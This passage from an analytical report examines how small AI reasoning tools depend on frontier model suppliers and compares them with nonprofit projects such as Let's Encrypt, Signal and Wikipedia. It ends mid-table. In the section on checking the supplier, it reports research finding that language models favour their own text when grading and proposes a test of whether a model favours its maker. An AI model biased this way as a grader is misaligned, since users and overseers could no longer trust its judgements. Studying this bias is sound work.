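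Outside advice has limited influence once a company owns the feature. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta exclude countries with repressive governments from the first expansion of Community Notes until it could show that it protected contributors' privacy. Meta agreed to carry out this recommendation "in part" in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026. In September it began tests in sixteen Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, whose governments have jailed critics. No notes appear publicly during the tests, and professional fact-checking continues for now. Mündges objects that Meta has not defined what result would lead it to keep the fact-checkers.

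How long a copy lasts affects how much the original project achieved. Suppose a project persuades a company to launch a feature three months early, and 5 million people use it. If the company keeps the feature, or drops it on a date the project doesn't affect, the project adds 15 million user-months of use. If the company always planned an 18-month trial, the feature also ends three months earlier, so the project adds no user-months.

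Published code gives some protection, because other companies can use it after the first one loses interest. If X abandoned Community Notes, Meta's version would keep running. A social network that also wanted open data could start from the code and ratings X has already released.

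## Dependence on frontier companies' models

Many small projects pay to use models from the same companies that copy their designs. A tool built on one of these models can improve in an afternoon when the company releases a better one, but it can lose accuracy or stop working when the company retires the model, changes its terms or keeps its best model to itself.

### What a tool gets from its supplier

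A team that uses an API doesn't need its own hardware and pays almost nothing in months when nobody uses its tool. It can also buy search and bulk processing. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists web search at $10 per 1,000 searches and a 50% discount on jobs that can wait, which suits a literature review.

The team also gets improvements it did not pay to develop. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 5.2 points above its predecessor on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The price per token fell by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens or reusing stored ones. In forecasting, Metaculus' simple prompt gained about 0.9 points a month from new models alone. That is about 11 points a year, as much as the best scaffolding added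 in fall 2025.

But the supplier's own assistant usually gets the new model too. Suppose a new model cuts a tool's error rate from 10% to 5% and the assistant's from 20% to 10%. The tool makes half as many errors as before, but its lead over the assistant has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 5. Better models help the tool's users, but they increase the tool's counterfactual impact only if it gains more from them than the assistant does.

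### What two jobs cost

Suppose a literature tool screens 1,000 papers. For each paper, it sends the model the abstract and the selection criteria, together about 1,000 tokens, and gets back a 200-token judgement. It then sends PDFs of the 100 papers that pass and gets back 2,000 tokens of data on each. Anthropic estimates that a typical PDF takes 125,000 tokens. Finally, the model reads all the extracted data and writes a 10,000-token report.

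A forecasting tool might make 28 model calls per question, like the prize winners on Metaculus. Suppose each call reads 10,000 tokens of news and writes 2,000, and the tool runs ten web searches per question.

| Claude model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Review of 1,000 papers | One forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $7.08 | $0.16 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $31.50 | $1.22 |
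| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $63.00 | $2.34 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $126.00 | $4.58 |

The prices are real, but the token counts are guesses except for the PDFs. OpenAI charges the same as Anthropic at two of these levels, with GPT-6.2 Sol matching Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra matching Fable 5.2 (Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

The PDFs account for $27 of the review's $31.50 cost on Sonnet 5.5. On Haiku 5.5, a long PDF also raises the rate, because Anthropic charges five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens. The team could send only the text of each paper, perhaps 11,000 tokens, which would cut the cost of the Sonnet review to $8.70. But plain text loses the figures and can scramble the tables, and tables caused most of Elicit's errors in the test by Helms Andersen and colleagues.

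Price per token is a poor guide to the total cost of a task, because models differ in how much they write before they answer. On a coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task on its "high" effort setting, while Opus 5.5, at half the token price, averaged $12.82 on its highest setting for nearly the same score. Fable's highest setting cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than the setting below it (Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). A team therefore has to measure the cost of its own task on each model.

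The standard paid plans for ChatGPT and Claude have long cost about $20 a month. At Sonnet prices, $20 would pay for 16 forecasts or about two thirds of a review. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude can spread the cost of heavy users over the many subscribers who ask a few questions a week. A small tool tends to attract people who need the expensive tasks, so it has to charge by use or set limits. Elicit replaced its limits on each type of task with a monthly usage pool in June 2026, when its research agent began to do more work per request.

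### Prices, limits and retired models

Prices mostly fell in 2026, but some were guaranteed only for a limited time. Outlook Business' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol prices for developers* reported that in August OpenAI cut the model's price by more than 20% for three months. OpenAI later promised that price until at least November 21. Anthropic scheduled a price increase for one Claude model on September 1, then cancelled it. Developers who planned around either date were lucky, because OpenAI's newer Sol models cost half as much. A team that sells year-long subscriptions is still betting that its supplier's prices won't rise during the year.

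Suppliers also limit how much a customer can use. Anthropic puts its API customers in tiers, and a customer who outgrows the top one has to negotiate with the sales team. Flat-rate plans also have limits, which can tighten while API prices fall. When Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, Anthropic said it cost up to 45% less than the previous version. The discount was on text that a model reads again from storage, and it applied only to customers who pay by the token. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026) reports that two days after the release, Max plan subscribers were complaining that they used up a five-hour allowance in as little as 15 to 20 minutes.

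The most predictable problem is that companies retire models, after which every request to them fails. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Elicit had included Sonnet 4.5 in a comparison of models less than a year earlier. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. The five Claude models from 2025 that Anthropic has retired so far lasted 12 to 14 months from the date in their names, so a team that tests its tool carefully on one model will have to repeat the work about once a year.

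These failures can affect people who never chose the model. Make, whose software connects other programs, warned customers that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after June 15, 2026 (Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*). OpenAI also announced shutdowns for July 23, and the list in *Deprecation notice* includes two versions of GPT-4o with built-in web search, an obvious base for a fact-checking tool.

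When an epistemic tool moves to a replacement model, accuracy figures published for the old model are weak evidence of the tool's accuracy. Nobody can exactly repeat a systematic review that used Sonnet 4.5, although repeatability is one of the main reasons to do a systematic review. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can no longer use retired models in comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the models' weights and hopes to make old models publicly available again, but has set no date.

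### Changed terms and cut-offs

Suppliers can also withdraw a feature while still selling the models. In May 2026 OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service, which let customers train a model further on their own examples. New customers can no longer use it, and existing ones can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, according to the email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Tuning a small model is a cheap way to do a narrow job millions of times, such as labelling sentences that contain a checkable claim. A team that did this through OpenAI can keep using its model for a while but soon won't be able to retrain it.

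In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API. Temperature controls how much a model's answers to the same request vary. Developers of extraction tools often set it to zero to get nearly the same answer each time, while a forecaster might raise it to collect varied estimates and average them. Anthropic advises developers to guide the model with prompts instead, which gives them less exact control.

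Frontier companies sometimes cut off access to their models because of competition. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding assistant, had to its Claude models, with less than five days' notice. At the time, the press was reporting that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The sale fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude because its terms forbid customers from using the service to build competing products.

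A ban on competing products, read broadly, could cover a literature tool that does the same job as Claude's research mode. But both of these cases involved a rival frontier developer, and a small company that buys tokens is a customer worth keeping. A nonprofit is much more likely to lose access to a model because it is retired than because of a dispute over competition.

### Models that companies hold back

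Until recently, anyone could rent a frontier developer's best model soon after its release, so a small team could build on the same model that powered the developer's own assistant. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely, and proposes laws that would limit the pace of development. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

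The strongest models already have restricted versions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon first to selected cybersecurity defenders, and in early November most developers could use only its sibling model, Argon. Elicit, whose main customers are drug companies, might qualify for a life sciences programme, but a fact-checking charity probably wouldn't.

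Frontier companies' internal models may be much stronger than the ones outside toolmakers can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and said staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some see a compromise in giving outsiders products built on a model, for business, science, mathematics and other fields, but not the model itself.

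That compromise would be bad for small research tools. The company's own research assistant could run on a model that no outside team can rent, and outsiders would have to make up the difference with scaffolding. In forecasting, a model one year ahead would cancel even the best scaffold's lead. Nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead the internal models are on such tasks.

Small tools might benefit if companies held back both their models and their products, because public assistants would also stop improving and would take longer to match a specialised tool. In the earlier example of 1,200 people with no equal alternative, a lead six weeks longer would add about 1,660 user-months. A delay by only one company would help much less, because the others would keep releasing new models and products.

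### Switching suppliers

The easiest way to avoid depending on one company is to write software that can use models from several. This also gives the team more of the credit for its tool under the Shapley method. But the model may then change overnight, which would change the tool's results.

In the AuditForecast results, moving the scaffold from GPT-5.4-mini to Gemini 3 Flash raised its error on the Kalshi questions by 20%, erasing the scaffold's entire gain. On Polymarket, the same move raised the error by 12%, and moving the other way would have lowered it.

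A team can't tell whether switching models will make its tool better or worse without a set of test questions whose answers it already knows. It should keep those questions on its own machines, because platforms that host them can close. OpenAI ran one where developers could store and run such tests, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists its shutdown date as November 30, 2026. Teams can build test sets for forecasting tools from past events and for literature tools from published reviews. Test sets for fact-checking tools will be harder to build, since professionals often disagree about the right verdict.

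### Open-weight models

Once a team has downloaded a model, nobody else can withdraw it or remove a setting the team relies on. The team can keep the same version for ten years if it needs to repeat a review.

Open-weight models are weaker than the frontier companies' models, but for some jobs the difference is small. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Two of them, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, matched the best proprietary models in Wang and colleagues' forecasting test once they could search. If American companies keep their best models internal, open-weight models will also be closer to the best that an outside team can rent.

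A new American rule could widen the gap again. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

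Suppose each Kimi model is six months behind the frontier on the day it comes out. With a new model every six months, the newest is between 6 and 12 months behind, or nine on average. With a new one every year, the average is 12 months. At Metaculus' rate of 0.9 points a month, the extra three months would lower a forecasting tool's score by about 2.7 points, a noticeable but not disastrous loss. The loss would be larger if less computing power also made each new model weaker. Moonshot might also stop publishing its weights, though models that people have already downloaded would keep working.

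Running a model in-house makes sense only for a busy tool or for confidential documents. If a server that could handle a large open-weight model rented for $20 an hour, it would cost about $14,600 a month whether or not anyone used it. The same money would pay for about 460 of the Sonnet reviews above. A smaller team can rent an open-weight model by the token from a hosting company. The team gives up some confidentiality, but if the host raises its prices or drops the model, it can switch to another host with the same model in a few hours.

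Grants of API credits help, but they are the weakest defence. A $10,000 grant would cover about 317 Sonnet reviews, but it gives the team a reason to build around the donor's model. When the credits run out, the team has to start charging users or find another donor. Vetted access to restricted models would be more valuable, because the team can't buy that access on the open market.

### Checking the company that supplies the model

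The problem is worse for a tool meant to check AI companies' claims or the truthfulness of their assistants. Mozilla has long had a similar conflict, since Google funds much of the work on Firefox, which competes with Chrome. An epistemic tool also relies on the supplier's model for some of its judgments.

A language model may grade its own work too generously. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often tell their own summaries from those written by people and other models, and that the better a model was at this, the more it preferred its own. The models tested are now very old, and a model that favours its own text doesn't necessarily favour the company that made it. But if a tool uses Claude to grade answers from Claude and ChatGPT, somebody should compare Claude's grades with those of another company's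 model and of a person.

A team could easily test whether a model favours its maker. It could collect 200 claims about the safety or accuracy of the maker's products, copy the claims and their evidence with a rival's name substituted, and ask the model to judge both sets. If the verdicts favour the maker, the tool should not use that model to judge such claims. At 5,000 tokens of evidence and 500 tokens of verdict per judgement, all 400 judgements would cost about $6 on Sonnet 5.5.

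A company might also cut off a team that criticizes it, though there is no well-known case of a frontier developer cutting off a small tool because of a critical finding. When Anthropic ended OpenAI's access in 2025, it said it would still allow benchmarking and safety evaluations, but a company can change such a policy. A team's best protection is to have a second supplier ready and to save every answer it receives, since it can't query a model once the company retires it.

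Users can check much of what an AI tool for reasoning produces without trusting the company that supplied its model. If the tool claims that a passage supports a sentence, they can read the passage, and they can eventually compare a forecast with what happened. Relying on the supplier's model is most dangerous when readers can't check the output independently, as with a summary of the evidence on whether that company's own models are safe. For such summaries, an open-weight model and human reviewers are worth the extra cost.

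Outside tools can't check a company's strongest models if the company keeps them internal. Public benchmarks would then cover only weaker models, and fact-checkers couldn't measure how often the strongest ones are wrong. Amodei wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and writes that Anthropic has begun to work with some. This would let a few people examine unreleased models, but the company would control what they see, so they would depend on it even more than its API customers do.

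## Nonprofit and open projects that lasted beside dominant products

Small teams competed with large technology companies long before AI, and some of their projects are still running after ten or twenty years. Let's Encrypt, Signal, Wikipedia and Firefox are among the best known. For each, there is some evidence of what people would have used without it.

### Let's Encrypt and the encrypted web

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, so that nobody on the network can read or alter the page in transit. The website needs a certificate, a small file in which an outside body called a certificate authority confirms that the server belongs to that web address. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one site. Administrators often took more than an hour to install one, according to Aas, Barnes and colleagues in *Let's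 Encrypt*, the founders' account of the project.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. It issues certificates for free and automates the checks. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random code. The program puts the code at an agreed address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the code there, it issues the certificate, because only someone who controls the site could have put it there. Certificates expire after 90 days, and the program repeats the process before then.

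Aas and colleagues argue that free certificates and automation depend on each other. An authority can't afford to check millions of sites by hand if its certificates are free, and a company that hosts thousands of customers' websites can't easily automate a purchase for each one. Automation also kept the budget small. In a statement quoted by Cyber Security News, Let's Encrypt put its annual budget at $2.61 million in 2017, when it served 46 million websites, and about $3.35 million in 2020, when it served 192 million. The annual budget therefore rose by about half a cent for each additional website. Its parent, ISRG (2025), counts 762 million websites in its 2025 annual report.

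Technology companies have paid for much of Let's Encrypt's work. Corporate sponsors supplied 83% of the income of its parent nonprofit, ISRG, in 2018 and 40% in 2025, and ISRG lists Google, Meta and Cisco among its early backers. These companies gain from a safer web and hardly compete with Let's Encrypt.

Before Let's Encrypt launched, the encrypted share of page loads in Firefox grew by about one percentage point every four months, and afterwards it grew by about one point a month (Helme, *The encrypted web is coming*). A simple estimate of the share without Let's Encrypt continues the slower rate. The measured figures in the table come from Aas (2016), *Progress Towards 100% HTTPS, June 2016*; EFF (2017), the digital rights group that helped found the project; and Willison (2025).

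| Date | Encrypted page loads in Firefox | If the earlier trend had continued | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 39.5% | 39.5% | 0 |
| June 2016 | 45% | 41% | 4 |
| End of 2017 | 66% | 45.5% | 20.5 |
| December 2025 | About 80% | 69.5% | About 10 |

On this estimate the web reached 66% almost seven years early. That gives Let's Encrypt too much credit, because other things were also speeding up encryption. Google had begun to favour encrypted sites in its search rankings, and its Chrome browser started to label the others "Not Secure", as Timelines' *Timeline of HTTPS adoption* records. Companies that didn't need free certificates were also moving towards encryption. Google raised the encrypted share of its own traffic from 53% to 76% between January 2014 and January 2016, and Netflix announced that it would encrypt its video streams.

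Following individual sites gives a better estimate. Aas and colleagues tracked about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to January 2019. The number without encryption fell by 41,780, from 62,142 to 20,362, while the number using Let's Encrypt rose from almost none to 30,229. But 75% of the long-popular sites that used Let's Encrypt had earlier used another authority. At that rate, about 7,600 of the 30,229 were newly encrypted, which is 18% of the drop. If Let's Encrypt also accounted for 18% of the gap at the end of 2017, it had encrypted nearly 4% of page loads. In 2019 its certificates protected 3.6% of the secure connections made by people testing new versions of Firefox. The two measures differ, since one page can open many connections, but they suggest an effect of similar size.

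The effect on small websites was much larger. According to EFF, the first million certificates covered 2.5 million web addresses, over 90% of which browsers had never been able to reach through valid HTTPS. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) found that 98% of certificates in the first year went to sites outside the top million. Three hosting companies, Shopify, OVH and the owner of WordPress.com, accounted for 47% of the domains. Most of their customers probably never heard of Let's Encrypt, because their host switched it on for them.

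*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) compared HTTPS support across hosting companies, using the million most popular sites in August 2017. Among sites below the top 10,000, 49% of those at OVH, which installed Let's Encrypt certificates automatically, supported HTTPS. The figure was 24% at GoDaddy, which charged for certificates on most of its plans. The 25-point difference is a reasonable guess at the effect of free certificates on small sites, although the two companies' customers may differ in other ways. Cloudflare, a company, also gave its customers free, automatic encryption, and 81% of its less popular sites had it. However, only sites that send their traffic through Cloudflare can use that encryption.

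Somebody else might have built Let's Encrypt too. In 2012 a team at Mozilla was working on a free automated certificate authority while a group from the University of Michigan and EFF developed a way to issue certificates automatically. The two groups merged in May 2013. If either had given up, the other might have finished alone, perhaps a year or two later. But Mozilla and EFF both provided early funding, so either group would have found it harder to launch alone.

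The page-load estimate leaves out an indirect effect. Aas and colleagues say that widespread encryption allowed browsers to start warning people about unencrypted pages. Google would have found it harder to have Chrome mark a village football club's website as insecure if fixing it had cost the club $178 a year.

### Signal and WhatsApp

Signal is a free messaging app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. Its published encryption rules, called the Signal Protocol, give each message a new key, so someone who steals one key can read very little of the conversation. In April 2016, *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete* (moxie0, 2016), a post by Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, announced that the protocol protected every chat and call between people with the latest versions of WhatsApp. WhatsApp then had about a billion users.

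WhatsApp might have encrypted its messages without Signal's help. Its founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, began adding encryption in 2013 and stepped up the work in 2014 after Marlinspike contacted them, according to a Wired story that Citi FM republished. Apple had already encrypted iMessage in 2011. Signal therefore probably contributed a better design and an earlier finish. There is no record of how much earlier, but at WhatsApp's size each month gained meant about a billion more user-months of encrypted messaging.

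An earlier finish may also have mattered because both of WhatsApp's founders had left by 2018, four years after Facebook bought it. Facebook's own Messenger added Signal's protocol in 2016, but only for conversations where users chose it, and did not encrypt messages by default until December 2023. If WhatsApp's encryption had still been unfinished when its founders left, it might have been delayed as long as Messenger's. This comparison is better evidence of how much the founders mattered than of how much Signal did, since Messenger's managers had the same protocol and took seven more years to make it the default.

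Signal's early development was cheap. Its developers received about $3 million between 2013 and 2016 from the Open Technology Fund, which the American government finances. Running the app costs much more. In *Privacy is Priceless, but Signal is Expensive*, Whittaker and Lund (2023) put its infrastructure at about $14 million a year and its staff of about 50 at $19 million, and expected a total of $50 million a year by 2025. Donations cover part of this, along with a loan from Acton, who made a fortune from the sale of WhatsApp and is a kind of benefactor few nonprofits can expect.

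Signal's largest infrastructure cost is the $6 million a year it pays phone companies and other suppliers to deliver codes that verify new users' phone numbers. Whittaker and Lund complain that phone companies have raised their prices because they know apps will pay. Signal had more control over the cost of the feature that finds which of a user's contacts have the app without showing Signal the address book. At its peak, the feature needed nearly 600 servers and more than $2 million a year. Better algorithms and hardware cut the number of servers to about ten while traffic grew.

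### Wikipedia and its readers

Wikipedia began in 2001 as a side project of Nupedia, a free encyclopedia whose volunteers put every article through seven stages of expert review. The two projects shared founders, funding and a public purpose, but Nupedia finished about two dozen articles before it closed in 2003. By then Wikipedia, which anyone could edit, had more than 100,000 articles in English.

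Wikipedia outlasted commercial rivals from Microsoft and Google. Microsoft closed its encyclopedia, Encarta, in 2009. Google launched Knol in 2008, offering authors a share of advertising revenue, and closed it in 2012. By then, Wikipedia had more articles than a publisher could afford to commission, and search engines sent readers to it first.

Mainland China best shows what a world without Wikipedia would look like. The government has blocked the site since April 2019, and people can use a similar Chinese site, Baidu Baike, as Pew Research Center notes. Volunteers write much of Baidu Baike too, so a large free encyclopedia would probably exist without Wikipedia. But a search company would own it and decide what to display and who could copy it. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese censorship would affect any encyclopedia published there.

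The number of people who edit the English Wikipedia at least five times a month peaked at about 51,000 in 2007, fell to about 31,000 by 2013, and has partly recovered since. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, raises more than $170 million a year, mostly in small donations. Editors and donors start as readers, so a loss of readers could eventually reduce both.

Wikipedia has begun to lose human visitors. In 2025 visits seemed to be holding up until the Wikimedia Foundation found that a surge in traffic from Brazil came from bots designed to look human. After it improved its detection, it found that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. UTS (2025) cites an outside estimate that visitors fell by 23% over the three years to March 2025. Bots and crawlers made more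 than 88 billion page views in 2025. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the foundation blames chatbots trained on its articles and search engines that summarise them, and warns of fewer volunteers and donors. If donations fell in line with page views, an 8% drop would cost about $14 million a year.

The Wikimedia Foundation sells large users a fast, reliable feed of Wikipedia articles, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity as customers alongside Google. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy the text for free, so the companies are paying for convenience, and the foundation can't raise the price very far. The payments can replace lost donations, but they can't replace the corrections readers might have made, because someone who gets a summary from Gemini never sees the "edit" button.

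### Firefox and the money from Google

In 2004 Microsoft's Internet Explorer accounted for more than 90% of web browsing, and Microsoft had released no major version since 2001. In 2003 it had said that new versions would come only with new editions of Windows. The Mozilla Foundation, which started in 2003 with $2 million from AOL, released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004. Firefox had tabs, blocked pop-up advertisements, and opened nearly all the pages that Internet Explorer could. Three months later Microsoft announced a new Internet Explorer for Windows XP, the edition people already had.

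Few cases offer evidence of influence as good as Firefox's, because Microsoft had published its plan and then changed it. Internet Explorer 7 came out in October 2006, about three months before the next Windows. People who kept Windows XP for years gained the most, since they would otherwise have had no new Microsoft browser. Security problems were also embarrassing Microsoft at the time, so Firefox was probably only part of the reason for the change.

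Firefox's share of browsing reached about a third in 2009 and fell below 3% by 2025. Google had hired several Firefox engineers and in 2008 released Chrome, which it promoted on its search page and built into Android phones. Microsoft's improvements and Google's hiring both spread what Firefox had done and left people fewer reasons to use Firefox.

Mozilla has stayed solvent because Google pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. Mozilla's revenue was $653 million in 2023. Its finance chief testified in 2025, during the American antitrust case against Google, that Firefox brings in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of that comes from Google. Google therefore supplies roughly three quarters of Mozilla's revenue (0.90 × 0.85). The judge could have ended the payments, but ruled that September that they could continue without exclusivity.

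Mozilla also put staff time and money into Let's Encrypt. Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla led the Mozilla team that worked on it from 2012, after Firefox's market share had started to fall. Judging Firefox by its number of users in 2025 would leave out this work.

### Projects that faded

Studying only these four leads to survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons from successes without checking whether the failures had the same qualities. If nine in ten lasting projects had a nonprofit owner, but so did nine in ten forgotten ones, there would be little evidence that nonprofit ownership helps projects last.

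Let's Encrypt had several free predecessors. DANE, published in 2012, would have let a website vouch for its own encryption key through the internet's address system. Sovereign Keys and MonkeySphere offered other ways to prove a server's identity without a paid certificate. Aas and colleagues report that no major browser supports DANE and that servers hardly use it. Browser makers and websites each had no reason to adopt it before the other did. Starting in 2011, the commercial authority StartCom issued free certificates that browsers accepted, but it limited them to non-commercial use and charged to cancel them. The fee caused trouble in 2014, when the Heartbleed security flaw forced many sites to replace their certificates at once.

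Diaspora is a social network that lets people keep their data on servers they choose. Four students raised about $200,000 for it in 2010, twenty times their goal, as anger about privacy on Facebook grew. In 2012 they handed it to volunteers, who still maintain it for a small number of users.

Firefox OS, Mozilla's operating system for cheap phones, went on sale in 2013, and Mozilla gave up on phones at the end of 2015. Developers had little reason to write apps for so few users, and the phones lacked WhatsApp, which many buyers in poorer countries considered essential. The project still had some influence, because a company later built KaiOS from its code. KaiOS was sold on more than 100 million simple phones, many of them with WhatsApp.

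| Project | Outcome | What its first users needed from others |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | 762 million websites in 2025 | Nothing, since existing browsers accepted its certificates |
| Firefox | A third of browsing in 2009, under 3% in 2025 | Nothing, since it opened existing websites |
| Wikipedia | Still one of the most visited sites | Nothing as readers, but volunteers had to write it |
| Signal | Millions of daily users, and its protocol in WhatsApp | Friends with the app, though early versions also sent ordinary texts |
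| DANE | Almost no use | Support from browser makers |
| Diaspora | A small volunteer project | Friends willing to join |
| Firefox OS | Phones abandoned after about two years | Apps from other companies |

The projects that faded were not much use until other people changed what they did. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem in October 2014 by persuading IdenTrust, an established authority, to vouch for its certificates. Seven projects are too few to prove a rule, and the failures among them are ones famous enough to be remembered. But the pattern is encouraging for most AI research tools and forecasters, which are useful even to their first user. It is less encouraging for deliberation software, which needs many participants.

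### What AI tools can copy

Being free helped Let's Encrypt because its rivals charged, but it did little for Diaspora because Facebook was also free. General-purpose assistants have free versions too, so a free epistemic tool undercuts them only on the heavy work they ration or charge for, which is also the most expensive work to give away. With the token counts assumed earlier, one forecast costs $0.16 on Claude Haiku 5.5 and $1.22 on Sonnet 5.5. If 100,000 people each asked ten questions a month, the tool would cost $1.9 million a year on Haiku or $14.6 million on Sonnet. The Sonnet figure is about what Signal spent on infrastructure in 2023 for an app that millions of people use every day.

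Those costs will fall, as the cost of Signal's contact finder did. Signal gave users the same result with fewer servers and less money, but an AI team that gets cheaper tokens may have to spend the savings on a stronger model because its rivals are improving too. Forecasts and literature reviews can always improve, so a richer company can overtake a small team. Free certificate authorities don't face this problem because browsers treat a free certificate exactly like a $399 one of the same type, so a richer authority can't make a better one.

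A shared standard can keep an idea in use in other organisations' products. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical rules for the internet, published the Let's Encrypt method as a standard that any authority can use, and the Signal Foundation says it publishes its technology so that other companies will adopt it. Publication isn't enough, because DANE was also a published standard and was not widely adopted. ClaimReview, the fact-checkers' tag, lost most of its value when Google stopped displaying it. Developers of an epistemic tool can set a standard cheaply, for example a common format for recording forecasts or linking a claim to its source passage, because a file format costs nothing per query. Several large companies' products need to read the format, so that no single company can end it.

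Volunteers gave Wikipedia an advantage its rivals couldn't buy, though Nupedia also had volunteers and wasted their time. AI makes this advantage smaller for text, since a model can draft an article for a few dollars, as PaperQA2 did with its articles on human genes. Human judgement is harder to replace. Volunteers' ratings still decide which Community Notes appear, even when AI writes them, and Metaculus gets forecasts from people who enjoy the contest. A tool that collects such judgements has data that stays useful as models improve, provided that people keep visiting. If assistants answer with the tool's data and send nobody back, it will face the same loss of visitors as Wikipedia, without Wikipedia's donors to fund it.

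Trust is the advantage nonprofits mention most. Whittaker and Lund say that Signal has no investors pressing it to sacrifice privacy for growth, a claim WhatsApp's owner would find hard to make. But similar promises didn't win Diaspora or Firefox OS many users, and the Firefox browser lost nine tenths of its market share under a nonprofit owner. People seldom switch products only because the owner has good intentions. Trust mattered more when experts could check whether a product deserved it and choose for everyone else, as browser makers did when they accepted Let's Encrypt and WhatsApp's engineers did when they adopted an open protocol. For a reasoning tool, the equivalent buyers would be hospital committees, newsrooms or parliaments, which can inspect a method before thousands of people rely on it.

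A team that uses another company's model can promise users less than Signal can. It can publish its prompts and test results, but not the model's training data or the reasons for the model's errors. Let's Encrypt also began by depending on another organization, IdenTrust, to have its certificates accepted, but by August 2018 every major browser and operating system trusted it directly. A small AI team can't become independent in the same way, because it can't train its own frontier model. The closest it can come is to use an open-weight model, which at least lets outsiders rerun the tool and check that it gives the answers the team reported.

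## What became of the funded projects

Let's Encrypt has been issuing certificates for eleven years, whereas the main programmes for AI epistemic tools began only in 2025. Their projects have had less than two years, which is too short to judge their effect on anyone's decisions but long enough to see which are still running and whether a larger company now offers something comparable.

### Where the money came from

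In early 2025 Elicit held a hackathon with Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. About 40 people took part, the judges looked at nine prototypes, and three winners shared $10,000. One team used language models to check 100 published papers for errors serious enough to justify retraction. Another simulated the participants in a Polis-style vote. Two of the nine prototypes had no working demonstration, and the organisers or the builder doubted the quality of the model's output in three others.

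The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid participants $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks, from July 14 to October 3, 2025. They built roadmaps and prototypes with advice from experts, then presented them to possible funders, including the foundation. The foundation said it might continue to support some projects or help turn them into organisations. According to Young, whose AI note writer for X the foundation helped fund, much of the foundation's money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

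The largest programme shrank before it made its grants. In its December 2025 newsletter, Coefficient Giving announced a call for projects that use AI to improve forecasting and support sound decisions. Its *Request for Proposals* gives a planned total of $8 million to $10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million for six months to two years of work. Besides forecasting systems, the funder wanted fact-checkers and programs that trace claims to their original sources or analyse arguments. Applications closed on February 6, 2026. On February 25 the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer proposals than planned. The fund closed on March 30, though Coefficient Giving still makes some forecasting grants through other funds.

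Other money is available, mostly from funds with wider aims. In 2026 EA Funds, an effective altruism grantmaker, replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which concentrates on AI safety and governance but also supports forecasting. *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, lists AI for epistemics among the subjects for which Coefficient Giving will fund fellowships, courses and workshops. The Future of Life Foundation has not decided whether to run another fellowship. A builder who wants a grant for a citation checker may now have to compete with researchers working directly on AI safety.

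### Twelve projects

The nine hackathon prototypes and three projects by people connected with the fellowship make a small sample.

| Latest known outcome | Projects |
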